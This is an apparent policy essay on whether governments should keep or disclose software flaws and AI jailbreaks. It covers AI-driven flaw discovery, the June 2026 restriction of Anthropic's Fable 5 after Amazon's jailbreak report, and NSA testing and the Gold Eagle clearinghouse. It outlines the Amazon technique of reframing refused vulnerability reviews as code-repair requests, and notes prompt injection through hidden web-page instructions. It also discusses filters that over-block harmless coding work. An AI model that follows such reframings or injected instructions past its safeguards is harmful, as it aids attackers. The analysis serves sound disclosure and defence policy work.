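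A board that reviews undisclosed flaws every year should compare each flaw's value over the coming year with its risk over that year, and disregard what the agency has already gained from it. If the risk is constant, a flaw that has stayed secret for five years is as likely to come out next year as one found last week. In practice the older flaw may be a little safer, because the easy flaws will have come out early, leaving the well-hidden ones. But that is true only if people keep searching in the same way, and their methods have changed.

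### What AI does to the odds

The 2017 studies describe a time when people looked for flaws with the help of fairly simple tools. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and attack. New entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Help Net Security.

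The flaws that Google attributed to AI were also more serious. Half of them let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26 percent of the others. Google's researchers think this is largely because defenders tend to use AI to examine important infrastructure. If they are right, an agency keeping a flaw in that infrastructure secret faces a greater risk that defenders will find it too.

Attacks have grown too, but far less than discoveries. Google recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in the whole of 2025. The average number of exploited zero-days rose from 8 to 11 a month.

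The security company VulnCheck identified 1,061 vulnerabilities that people had found with AI's help in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, about the same share as for all vulnerabilities. But CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) points out that the big AI bug-hunting programs started only in April and May, so VulnCheck's figures mostly cover the period before them. Microsoft's monthly update in June fixed a record 206 vulnerabilities, and July's fixed 622.

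The public catalogue also lags behind what AI has found. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, but only 126 had become catalogue entries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. Attackers had exploited one. Google says the catalogue has no standard label for flaws found by AI, and that cloud companies often repair such flaws without asking for an entry.

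None of this shows how many retained flaws AI has exposed. If an agency holds fifty, the doubling of the catalogue might have exposed ten of them or none. AI may be finding shallow mistakes that people never bothered to look for, in which case others are still fairly unlikely to find a deep flaw in old code. It may also be searching old code more thoroughly than people did. The catalogue omits flaws found by criminals until someone detects their use in an attack.

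The agencies could find out how many of their retained flaws somebody else has found by checking each new catalogue entry against their own lists, and presumably they already do. ODNI could then publish that number each year. It would reveal nothing about any particular flaw, and it would be better evidence on q than anything now public.

Without that number, one can only test assumptions. If AI doubled the discovery rate behind RAND's lifespan figure, the average life of a secret flaw would fall to about three and a half years and q would rise from 13.5 to 25 percent a year. In the router example, the intelligence would have to be worth about $126 million a year, instead of $68 million, to justify keeping the flaw secret. The catalogue's growth makes doubling a reasonable case for a board to test, though it is not a forecast.

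More discovery doesn't always mean more harm. When a defender finds the flaw, the vendor fixes it and the public loses nothing, so the average loss L goes down even as q goes up. Patrick Garrity, who wrote VulnCheck's report, thinks AI has so far helped defenders more than attackers. But discovery by defenders is a weak argument for keeping flaws, because a flaw that a defender will probably expose next year is also worth less to the agency.

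AI could also reduce f. Google's researchers suggest that most of the growth in attacks involves flaws the vendor has already disclosed, possibly because AI helps attackers turn a patch or an announcement into an exploit. VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's catalogue entry to its known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, so disclosure now gives less protection to users who take three months to install a patch. But over the same period, the share of exploited flaws that attackers were already using by the day of publication fell from about 29 to 23 percent, so a larger share of victims had at least some warning.

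### Few flaws or many

How much harm a report prevents also depends on whether attackers can use another flaw instead. Eric Rescorla argued in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005) that finding and patching vulnerabilities does little good in the long run. If a large program contains thousands of flaws, fixing one leaves attackers with plenty of others.

The security researcher Dan Geer took the opposite view in 2014. According to Ablon and Bogart, he thought vulnerabilities were sparse enough for the United States government to corner the market in them. Ablon and Bogart place Schneier among those who think flaws are plentiful.

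The number of flaws in a program affects both the chance that others will find a particular one and how much fixing it helps. If a program has 1,000 equally well-hidden flaws and outsiders find 50 a year, any one secret flaw has a 5 percent chance of being found that year, and an attacker who loses it to a patch has many others to use. If the program has only 100 flaws and outsiders still find 50 a year, the chance is 50 percent, and each repair removes a larger share of what attackers could use. Disclosure is therefore more valuable when flaws are scarce. A high rate of rediscovery is some evidence of scarcity, although it may just mean that everyone uses the same tools.

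When flaws are abundant, an agency can replace the ones it reports, so abundance reduces V. Schneier can therefore believe that flaws are plentiful and still want agencies to report them. Ablon and Bogart say that some people would instead see abundance as a reason for secrecy.

Finding a flaw to replace a disclosed one takes skilled people, and there aren't many. Ablon and Bogart collected estimates of the number of top-level exploit writers worldwide, which ranged from about 300 to 3,000. An agency short of such people could lose months of work with each disclosure even if the software had many other flaws. AI should ease that shortage, which would lower V further.

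Some real flaws are better hidden than others, and flaws tend to cluster. Researchers told Ablon and Bogart that when someone publishes a flaw, many others search the same part of the program and find more. Aitel counts this against disclosure, but it benefits users, and it means that f can be larger than the danger from the single reported flaw would suggest.

Some evidence suggests that steady repair works. In a simulation by Katie Moussouris and Michael Siegel, the rediscovery rate was 9 percent for immature software and less than 1 percent for heavily tested software, though according to Herr and colleagues they had not published a formal paper on it. The 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox with Mythos are a more concrete example. Rescorla's argument will get weaker each year if AI can remove old flaws faster than programmers add new ones. Otherwise, he may still be right about the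 largest programs.

### Jailbreaks by the hundred

Flaws seem to be plentiful in some AI models, since Barton-Cooper and Gleave report tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Somebody will almost certainly find a universal jailbreak in those two. The chance that somebody will find the exact one a government is keeping could be quite low, but an attacker could use a different one.

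This makes a single report less useful. If a developer blocks one jailbreak out of two hundred, a determined attacker uses another. Because q × f × L is then small, the rule might seem to let a government keep the jailbreak if it is applied mechanically.

But V, the value of keeping the flaw secret, is even smaller. A spy agency has little use for a jailbreak and could assemble one from public techniques if it wanted to. Because jailbreaks are abundant, we should expect less from each report, but even a modest public benefit outweighs V, so their abundance doesn't give a government a reason to withhold a report.

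Reports do more good when they cover a whole family of attacks. Two hundred jailbreaks may be variations on a handful of tricks, and a developer that learns the tricks can train its safeguards to recognize combinations nobody has tried yet. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Google is less optimistic and says that such repairs require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts".

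AISI's repeated success against GPT-5.6 supports something in between, since OpenAI evidently fixed particular weaknesses without using up the supply.

How much this matters depends on the attacker. Fixing a jailbreak delays an expert who can find a replacement by only a few hours, but someone who copied it from a forum and couldn't have written it has to wait until another one appears. Unskilled attackers also gain the most from a model's help, since a state weapons laboratory has its own chemists. So f may be fairly high for the attackers a jailbreak would help most, even when hundreds of other jailbreaks remain, but it is much lower for a well-funded hacking group.

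### Filters and false alarms

A developer can often block a reported jailbreak by retraining a classifier or by lowering the score at which the system blocks a conversation. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more innocent people.

Because attacks are rare, a filter can easily block more harmless conversations than dangerous ones. Suppose 100 of a model's million daily conversations are dangerous. A filter that catches 90 of them and wrongly blocks one in 1,000 of the rest will block about 1,000 harmless conversations, or 11 for every dangerous one it catches. If the developer tightens the filter to catch 99, and false alarms rise to one in 100, it will block about 10,000 harmless conversations instead of 1,000 to stop nine more attacks.

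Those numbers are invented, but developers do face the trade-off. CNAS says that defending against the strongest attacks often means overcorrecting, as Anthropic did with the cautious filters on Fable 5. Overcorrecting does the most harm in cybersecurity, where defenders testing their own networks ask many of the same questions as attackers. By contrast, installing the patch for BlueKeep didn't stop anyone from doing ordinary work.

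Some jailbreaks may not be worth fixing, but that doesn't justify keeping them from the developer. A developer needs to know about a jailbreak to decide whether to tighten the filter, watch for the attack in its logs, check users' identities or accept the risk.

Retraining also can't guarantee a complete repair. As CNAS explains, a model learns the boundary between permitted and forbidden requests from examples, and never learns it perfectly. More examples move the boundary closer to where it should be, but some forbidden requests will always end up on the wrong side.

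Anthropic's January 2026 result is the best evidence that developers can still make models much harder to jailbreak. In that test, 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours produced no universal jailbreak, though CNAS notes that they did produce narrower ones.

By a standard statistical rule of thumb, if something never happens in n independent trials, one can be 95 percent confident that its true rate is below 3/n. With no successes in 198,000 attempts, that limit is about one in 66,000. An automated attacker who made a million attempts of the same kind could still succeed up to 15 times without contradicting Anthropic's result. The calculation understates the risk in one respect, because real attackers learn from their failures and invent methods that the testers never tried. AISI published such a method the next month.

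AISI's quick success against GPT-5.5 that April doesn't refute Anthropic's result, since OpenAI built the safeguards in that case. But the two cases suggest that f varies enormously between developers, and between versions of the same product. Reporting a universal jailbreak could set attackers back by hundreds of hours if such jailbreaks are as scarce as Anthropic's result implies, but it delays them very little if experts can find a new one in an afternoon. Government testers' reports should therefore help most when a developer's defenses are already strong. A developer with weak defenses probably needs to rebuild its safeguards before individual reports can help much.

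### Copies that nobody can recall

Reporting a jailbreak does the least good when the model is open-weight, because the person running it may be the attacker, who will keep the old copy. The owner of an unpatched Windows computer, by contrast, is a possible victim and has good reason to install the fix. Reporting does not fix the copies criminals already have, so f is zero for those copies.

Such a jailbreak also adds little harm, since the same criminals can remove the model's refusals without it. A report could still help the developer with its next model and could help other companies if the same technique works on their hosted models.

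Flaws that let an attacker hijack somebody else's agent are different, because the victim is again the person running the agent. Many are in the ordinary software around the model, which a vendor can patch, and users will want the patch. They also look easy to rediscover. People disclosed more than 1,500 vulnerabilities in AI-related software in the first eight months of 2026, according to Help Net Security. Nearly a quarter of the flaws in programs that serve models to users came from two basic kinds of mistake, one of which was failing to require a login.

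A spy agency might value such a flaw highly, so V could be large. But many people are searching the same new software, so q, the chance that someone else finds the flaw, is probably well above the 2017 rates, and a patch would protect most of those who installed it. On these figures, an agency could justify keeping the flaw only for a short time and only for use against an important target.

Sometimes the weakness is in the open-weight model itself, which may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. The developer can train the next version to resist them, but that doesn't protect a hospital whose agent runs on the current one. The hospital could still stop the agent from opening outside web pages or sending patients' records anywhere without a person's approval. For this kind of flaw, warning the people who run the model would prevent more harm than reporting it privately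 to the developer.

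## The jailbreak report that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models over a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found. The restrictions lasted 18 days, and the two sides never agreed in public about how dangerous the jailbreak was.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organizations for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for everyone. When its filters block a request, it passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the release date several times and nobody had objected.

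Some officials were already uneasy about Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organizations to the list of Mythos users after the administration approved an earlier list. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

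Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 in the week of its release. Amazon's researchers found a way past the safeguards and promptly told Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), it is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative or at the White House's request. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models too. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

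On Friday, June 12, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to deal with the problem. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a license before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The rule covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

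### What officials told Anthropic

According to sources who spoke to Fortune, Anthropic learned about the jailbreak from Amazon before the government acted. Accounts differ on what officials then added. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, cited a "national security threat" and gave no details. An administration official said that colleagues had already spent hours that morning trying to get the company to withdraw the model. *White House orders Anthropic to take down AI model Fable*, by Duncan, De Vynck and colleagues, cites two people familiar with the discussions who said officials offered few details.

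That night Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company complained that Lutnick's letter contained no specifics and that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. But Anthropic did have something to examine. It said in the same statement that it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order, and had checked that other models could do the same things.

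Anthropic's engineers therefore probably had Amazon's findings. They lacked confirmation that this was the report officials meant, and an explanation of why it alarmed the officials. A developer needs both pieces of information to fix the right flaw or to argue that it is harmless. Even with both, Anthropic could hardly have retrained the model's safeguards in 90 minutes, though that was enough time to withdraw the model.

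The administration says Anthropic refused to cooperate. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, wrote that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had reported the jailbreak. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies the partner as Amazon. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei declined (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). A source close to the company said Anthropic had never refused to fix anything (FOX Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

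Both accounts could be nearly true. Anthropic seems to have argued that the jailbreak was minor while leaving the model online. An official who had asked Anthropic to withdraw the model might well call that a refusal. One person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access.

Semafor reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said officials hadn't raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. If the suspicion did contribute, the order is weak evidence of how dangerous officials thought the jailbreak was, and Anthropic had no chance to respond to one of the main reasons for it.

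Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". According to S&P Global (2026), he said it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said CAISI was the part of the department that assesses models. CAISI doesn't seem to have published an assessment of the jailbreak.

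### What the Amazon researchers did

Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, whom Anthropic asked to review the report, has given the most detailed account. She helped write the international standards for vulnerability disclosure and serves on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). But Anthropic chose her, and she appears to have been the only outside expert who had read the report when she wrote about it.

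In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris explains that the researchers gathered open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security problems, but Fable 5 refused. The researchers then asked the models to repair the code, and they used a series of manual steps to turn the answers into scripts for testing the repairs.

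Moussouris doesn't consider this a bypass, because defenders need a model that can find a bug, fix it and check the fix. She thinks removing that ability would make the model worse at defense.

Anthropic later disclosed that in one case Fable 5 wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit a vulnerability. The code may be one of the test scripts that Moussouris describes, since an obvious way to check a patch is to attack the repaired program and see whether the attack fails. A criminal can also use such code as a starting point for an attack.

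### Whether the jailbreak was dangerous

Anthropic mainly argues that weaker models could do everything in the report. It found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration. In Anthropic's view, the researchers got past its filters only for requests in the "safety margin", which are probably harmless but blocked as a precaution.

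The administration believes the jailbreak gave access to Mythos itself. Sacks wrote that it is hard to call a way to operate a cyberweapon anything but serious. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the model's full hacking abilities. They have not published evidence for this, and Moussouris's description of Amazon's report doesn't support it.

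Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the results in the report were not dangerous, but it is weaker evidence about the technique itself. If the test flaws were easy enough for Haiku 4.5 to exploit, they couldn't show how much Fable 5 would have helped with difficult ones. Someone would have to try the same technique on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find, and see whether Fable 5 found and exploited them. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, but it doesn't describe a test of this kind.

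The simplicity of the technique also supports both sides' arguments. Anthropic mentioned it to show that nothing remarkable had happened. But if a plain request for repairs did get around the safeguards on the model's best hacking skills, almost anybody could have made that request. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* presents the government's case that, if people can easily jailbreak Fable's safeguards, the model could pose the kind of risks that would prompt intervention in other technologies.

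Dozens of security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. They use such models every day, so their opinion of what other models can do is worth taking seriously. Their opinion is weaker evidence about the jailbreak, because by Moussouris's account her colleagues had not read the report.

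Anthropic has the stronger case on the public evidence. It named the models it tested, so others could check at least part of its claim, and an expert described the report under her own name. The government's case depends mostly on unnamed officials. But nearly all the technical evidence came from Anthropic or a reviewer it picked, and CNAS still described the severity as contested two weeks after the shutdown.

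### How the models came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, but the talks were deadlocked by Tuesday. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown later met Lutnick, while Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Foreign employees of these organizations and of Anthropic could use the model. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and he left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

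Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore returned first. This makes sense if the danger depends mainly on who uses a model, because officials had approved every organization on the list. A jailbreak of Mythos 5 also matters less when its users already have permission to do most of what a jailbreak would allow. Anyone could sign up for Fable 5, so it depended on its safeguards.

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. He wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models and address them, to work with the government on procedures for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. He also reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments, according to TechCentral's *Washington backs down on Anthropic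 AI export curbs*.

### The new filter and what it cost

Anthropic says the classifier it trained during the shutdown blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. In the remaining cases, the company says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts the figure is based on or how well the classifier handles variations on the technique.

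The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic admits this but doesn't say how much more often. Moussouris had warned that any attempt to fix the behavior would weaken the model for defenders, and Anthropic's account partly supports her warning.

When the filter blocks a request, the request goes to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says can find the same vulnerabilities. So an attacker may lose very little on the tasks in Amazon's report. The filter protects the public mainly if the technique would also have worked on harder tasks, where Fable 5 is much better than Opus 4.8. If Anthropic is right that it wouldn't have worked on those, the filter's main benefit was getting the model back online, and it also blocks harmless requests from programmers.

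Anthropic reported that CAISI praised both the old and the new safeguards, but it is unclear when CAISI formed its opinion of the old ones. The order is hard to understand if CAISI held that opinion before June 12, but if it reached it only afterwards, the department may have acted before its own experts had finished their review. A dated statement from CAISI would show when it reached that opinion.

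### Anthropic's promises of June 30

When it announced the return of Fable 5, Anthropic made several commitments to the US government:

- **Early access:** Anthropic will assign technical staff to work with the officials who test its most advanced models and their safeguards before release.
- **Notice of jailbreaks:** It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks, notify officials and share the safeguards it builds in response.
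- **Threat reports:** It will show officials its reports on malicious use before publishing them, and take part in the vulnerability clearinghouse that the president ordered on June 2.
- **Joint research:** It will set up teams to work on the government's priorities in AI security and provide computing power for government tests.
- **A common standard:** It will work with officials and other companies on voluntary security and evaluation standards for the most advanced models.

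Anthropic also opened a program for outside researchers to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It promised to start deploying preliminary defenses against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirmed their severity.

The promise to notify officials matters most for disclosure, and it is fairly loose. Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are "significant", and it promises to report them "quickly" without setting a deadline. Going by its own judgment of the Amazon report, it might not have told the government about that jailbreak. Officials would probably expect to hear about the next one anyway, and Lutnick's letter gives them a way to punish Anthropic for not telling them. The promise, which Anthropic presents as cooperation, therefore has some of the force of a license condition, though nobody has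 written down what would breach it.

### Restricting a product because of a flaw

Officials used the jailbreak report as grounds for restricting Claude Fable 5, rather than keeping the jailbreak for the government's own use or simply passing it on to the developer. The government didn't find the jailbreak, and Anthropic seems to have known about it already, so the government had little left to disclose except its own reasoning.

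In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Zvi quotes a commentator who thought the NSA and Cyber Command wanted Fable 5 offline to keep the public from finding bugs that the agencies were saving for themselves. Zvi doubts it, and later events give the idea little support. The government restored Mythos 5 to more than 100 organizations before it allowed Fable 5 back, and such organizations use Mythos to find and repair vulnerabilities. Whatever the motive, the shutdown would have made the flaws that spy agencies keep slightly less likely to be discovered while defenders lacked a good bug-finding tool.

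The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a license. The department cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but applied the order to foreigners from all countries. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether answering a user's prompt exports anything, because the user never receives the model's parameters or code. A lawsuit filed on June 23 makes a similar argument.

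Kessler told Congress that such letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. On paper, then, Commerce could cut off hundreds of millions of people from a model with less internal review than the VEP requires before the NSA may keep a router vulnerability secret.

Restricting a model can still be the right response. If a jailbreak gave criminals a reliable way to attack hospitals and the developer needed two weeks to fix it, leaving the model online would be reckless. Restriction is practical for hosted models: Anthropic could shut Fable 5 down within hours, whereas Microsoft could not have switched off every computer with the BlueKeep flaw. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law that sets out a transparent and fair process.

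But the government can shut down only models that a company controls, which are also the easiest to repair. It could not have recalled the copies of open-weight models like Kimi K2.7, which Anthropic says found the same vulnerabilities. A shutdown therefore protects people only to the extent that the restricted model is more dangerous than the ones attackers can still use. Officials should have to show that it is more dangerous before ordering a shutdown, and in June they didn't do so publicly.

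A narrower order might have been enough. Anthropic could have sent all code-repair requests to Opus 4.8 while it trained the new filter. This would have annoyed programmers, but most other users would have kept access to the model. It would also have given both sides time to test whether the technique worked on harder problems.

### What companies may report next time

Nobody has shown that the shutdown changed what companies tell governments. Any effect can only be inferred, and the incentives conflict.

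A developer now has a reason to be careful about what it tells officials. If a report of a narrow jailbreak can take a company's best product offline for 18 days, its lawyers may prefer a strict definition of "significant" and fewer written findings. The same worry could affect testing by CAISI, which belongs to the department that issued the order. Developers' engineers who help CAISI's testers might wonder whether the next vulnerability report will lead to a license requirement.

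Outside finders face a different temptation, which is to let their own interests decide whom they tell. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, and there is no evidence that Jassy wanted the model withdrawn. But now that a call to the White House has led to a model's withdrawal, a company that wanted to hurt a competitor could take a jailbreak straight to officials and leave the developer to learn about it from them. Honest researchers might avoid telling officials, especially if they use the model in their own work. An Amazon engineer told Fortune that colleagues were joking that their company had "snitched".

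Fear of a shutdown could also make developers safer. A company that expects officials to hear about a jailbreak from someone else is better off reporting it first, with a fix under way. Kessler said companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate before release. One person familiar with the Fable order called it a "de-facto licensing regime" and told Axios that companies would not defy the White House.

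Early signs suggest that the largest developers, at least, will report more. Anthropic promised to share more than before. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved, though it said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. It also disclosed that AISI had repeatedly jailbroken the model, which a company afraid to report flaws would probably have left out. But the public wouldn't know about a jailbreak that a developer decided not to mention, and smaller companies with less to offer the government may have decided against reporting more.

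Officials could reduce the risk by promising that a developer who promptly reports its own jailbreak and blocks it by an agreed deadline won't face a restriction because of that report. The promise wouldn't apply if attackers were already using the jailbreak to cause serious harm. Officials could also commit to giving the developer the evidence in writing before any order takes effect. In the Fable case, that would have let both sides argue about the same document on Friday afternoon.

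## Who controls government access to models, civilian institutes or intelligence agencies

Ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5, President Trump gave the NSA the lead role in deciding which AI models need special government attention. CAISI, the civilian institute which had done most of the known testing, got no role of its own. This could affect disclosure, because CAISI can do little with a jailbreak except study it or report it, while the NSA's work includes breaking into foreign computers.

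In May 2026, Commerce officials were resisting a White House proposal to put an AI evaluation center inside the intelligence community, according to a Washington Post report cited in Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). The order Trump signed in June didn't create such a center, but it gave the NSA much of the authority the center might have had.

### What Executive Order 14409 says

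Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It gave officials 60 days to produce a secret test of how well AI models can hack and a voluntary arrangement for examining the strongest models early.

The order calls the secret test a "classified benchmarking process". Officials use it to set the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War. The Commerce Department isn't on that list, though officials have to consult it, through NIST, when they design the process. The order never mentions CAISI.

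A developer with a covered model can then give the government access to it for up to 30 days. Under the order, the 30 days end when the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, so officials may see a model well before the public does. Some press accounts instead describe the 30 days as the month before public release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing because he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026).

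Developers can't refuse the label, even if they refuse to give access. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, complained that the NSA uses a benchmark "you can't see or contest" to decide which models qualify. The law firm Ropes & Gray says that developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify, and that foreign companies may hesitate to submit one to an American spy agency.

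The order also says that nothing in its section on advanced models authorizes a mandatory license for releasing them. This limits only what officials may do under that section, so Commerce could still use export-control law, as it did with Fable 5.

### Flaws found during the tests

An NSA team that had a new model for 30 days would probably find some weaknesses in it, and the order has no rule about what should happen to those weaknesses. Officials are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the assessments cover how well a model can hack and needn't include ways to break its safeguards (jailbreaks). A separate provision sets up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, but it doesn't clearly cover jailbreaks either.

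The terms of access come closest to a rule on what the NSA may do with its access. The order makes access subject to appropriate requirements on confidentiality, use and nondisclosure, among other things. A strict limit on use could let the NSA only test a model, which should rule out turning a flaw in it into a spying tool. A weaker limit might only stop the agency from copying the model. Nondisclosure terms could keep officials from warning a second company whose model has the same weakness.

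Testing a model's hacking ability can also reveal flaws in other people's products. A model strong enough to be "covered" can presumably find vulnerabilities in ordinary software, as Mythos did in Firefox. If the NSA's benchmark includes real software, a test could reveal new zero-days in Windows or a popular router. The VEP should apply to these, but only if the NSA submits them, and the order doesn't mention doing so.

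### The framework that the White House did not publish

The deadline for the voluntary framework was August 1. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that a White House official said on August 3 that the administration had met the deadline, but wouldn't say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, officials went through the current draft with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House had no plans to let anyone else see it.

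The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. The official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well or badly on them, and the questions might reveal what the NSA knows about attacking networks. These reasons don't apply to the terms of access. Developers and their customers would learn a great deal from a published statement of who may use a flaw found during testing, and publishing it wouldn't help hackers.

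The White House also told developers that the program would exclude open-weight models, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). This is an odd choice for disclosure, because developers can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, so a month of testing before release would be more useful for these models than for hosted ones. Chinese developers might well have declined to take part, but American ones could have joined.

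It isn't clear whether or when the program began. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August that the agency wanted "access to all the models", but he didn't name the companies it was talking to or say whether any had handed over an unreleased model.

### Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws

The same order created the clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle, which the White House launched on July 14, 2026. The order required the Treasury to form it in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA, so the NSA's formal role in setting it up was advisory. At the launch, the administration hadn't specified who would run the clearinghouse from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The Treasury houses it, with support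 from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

CISA and the Treasury launched the software for it in August. From the descriptions in ExecutiveGov and the National Law Review, a report seems to pass through four steps:

1. A participant sends Gold Eagle a report of a vulnerability, typically one that AI helped to find.
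2. Gold Eagle checks whether the flaw is real and whether someone has already reported it.
3. If the report meets CISA's requirements for coordinated disclosure, it opens a case in VINCE, the platform that CISA already used for such cases.
4. The CERT Coordination Center, which runs VINCE, works with the vendor on a fix.

The CERT Coordination Center belongs to Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research center sponsored by the Department of War, which also contains the NSA. The National Law Review considers this a strength, because such centers have to be independent and free of conflicts of interest so that companies can trust them with secrets. This is reassuring about the people who handle the fourth step, but less so about the first two steps, when the agencies that run Gold Eagle still have the report.

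No published rule seems to prevent an agency from using a submitted flaw for spying before the vendor fixes it. In the weeks after the launch, the National Law Review found no guidance on confidentiality or on how officials would set priorities, and it advised companies to consider how regulators might use what they submitted. The main legal protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. According to Mondaq, it provides for confidentiality and shields companies that share threat information from some lawsuits, antitrust claims and regulatory action. But it was due to expire on September 30, 2026, and Mondaq advised companies to check whether it covered Gold Eagle. Most of these protections address what might happen to the company rather than what the NSA might do with the flaw.

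None of this shows that the NSA reads Gold Eagle's reports. The risk depends on who has access and how long a flaw waits for a patch. Katie Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that the CERT Coordination Center doesn't have enough analysts for a program this size. She expects that without more money, reports could wait for weeks or months. An intelligence agency that could see the queue would have a supply of unpatched vulnerabilities during that time. The White House could solve this problem by promising, as the NCSC has, to disclose whatever outsiders report.

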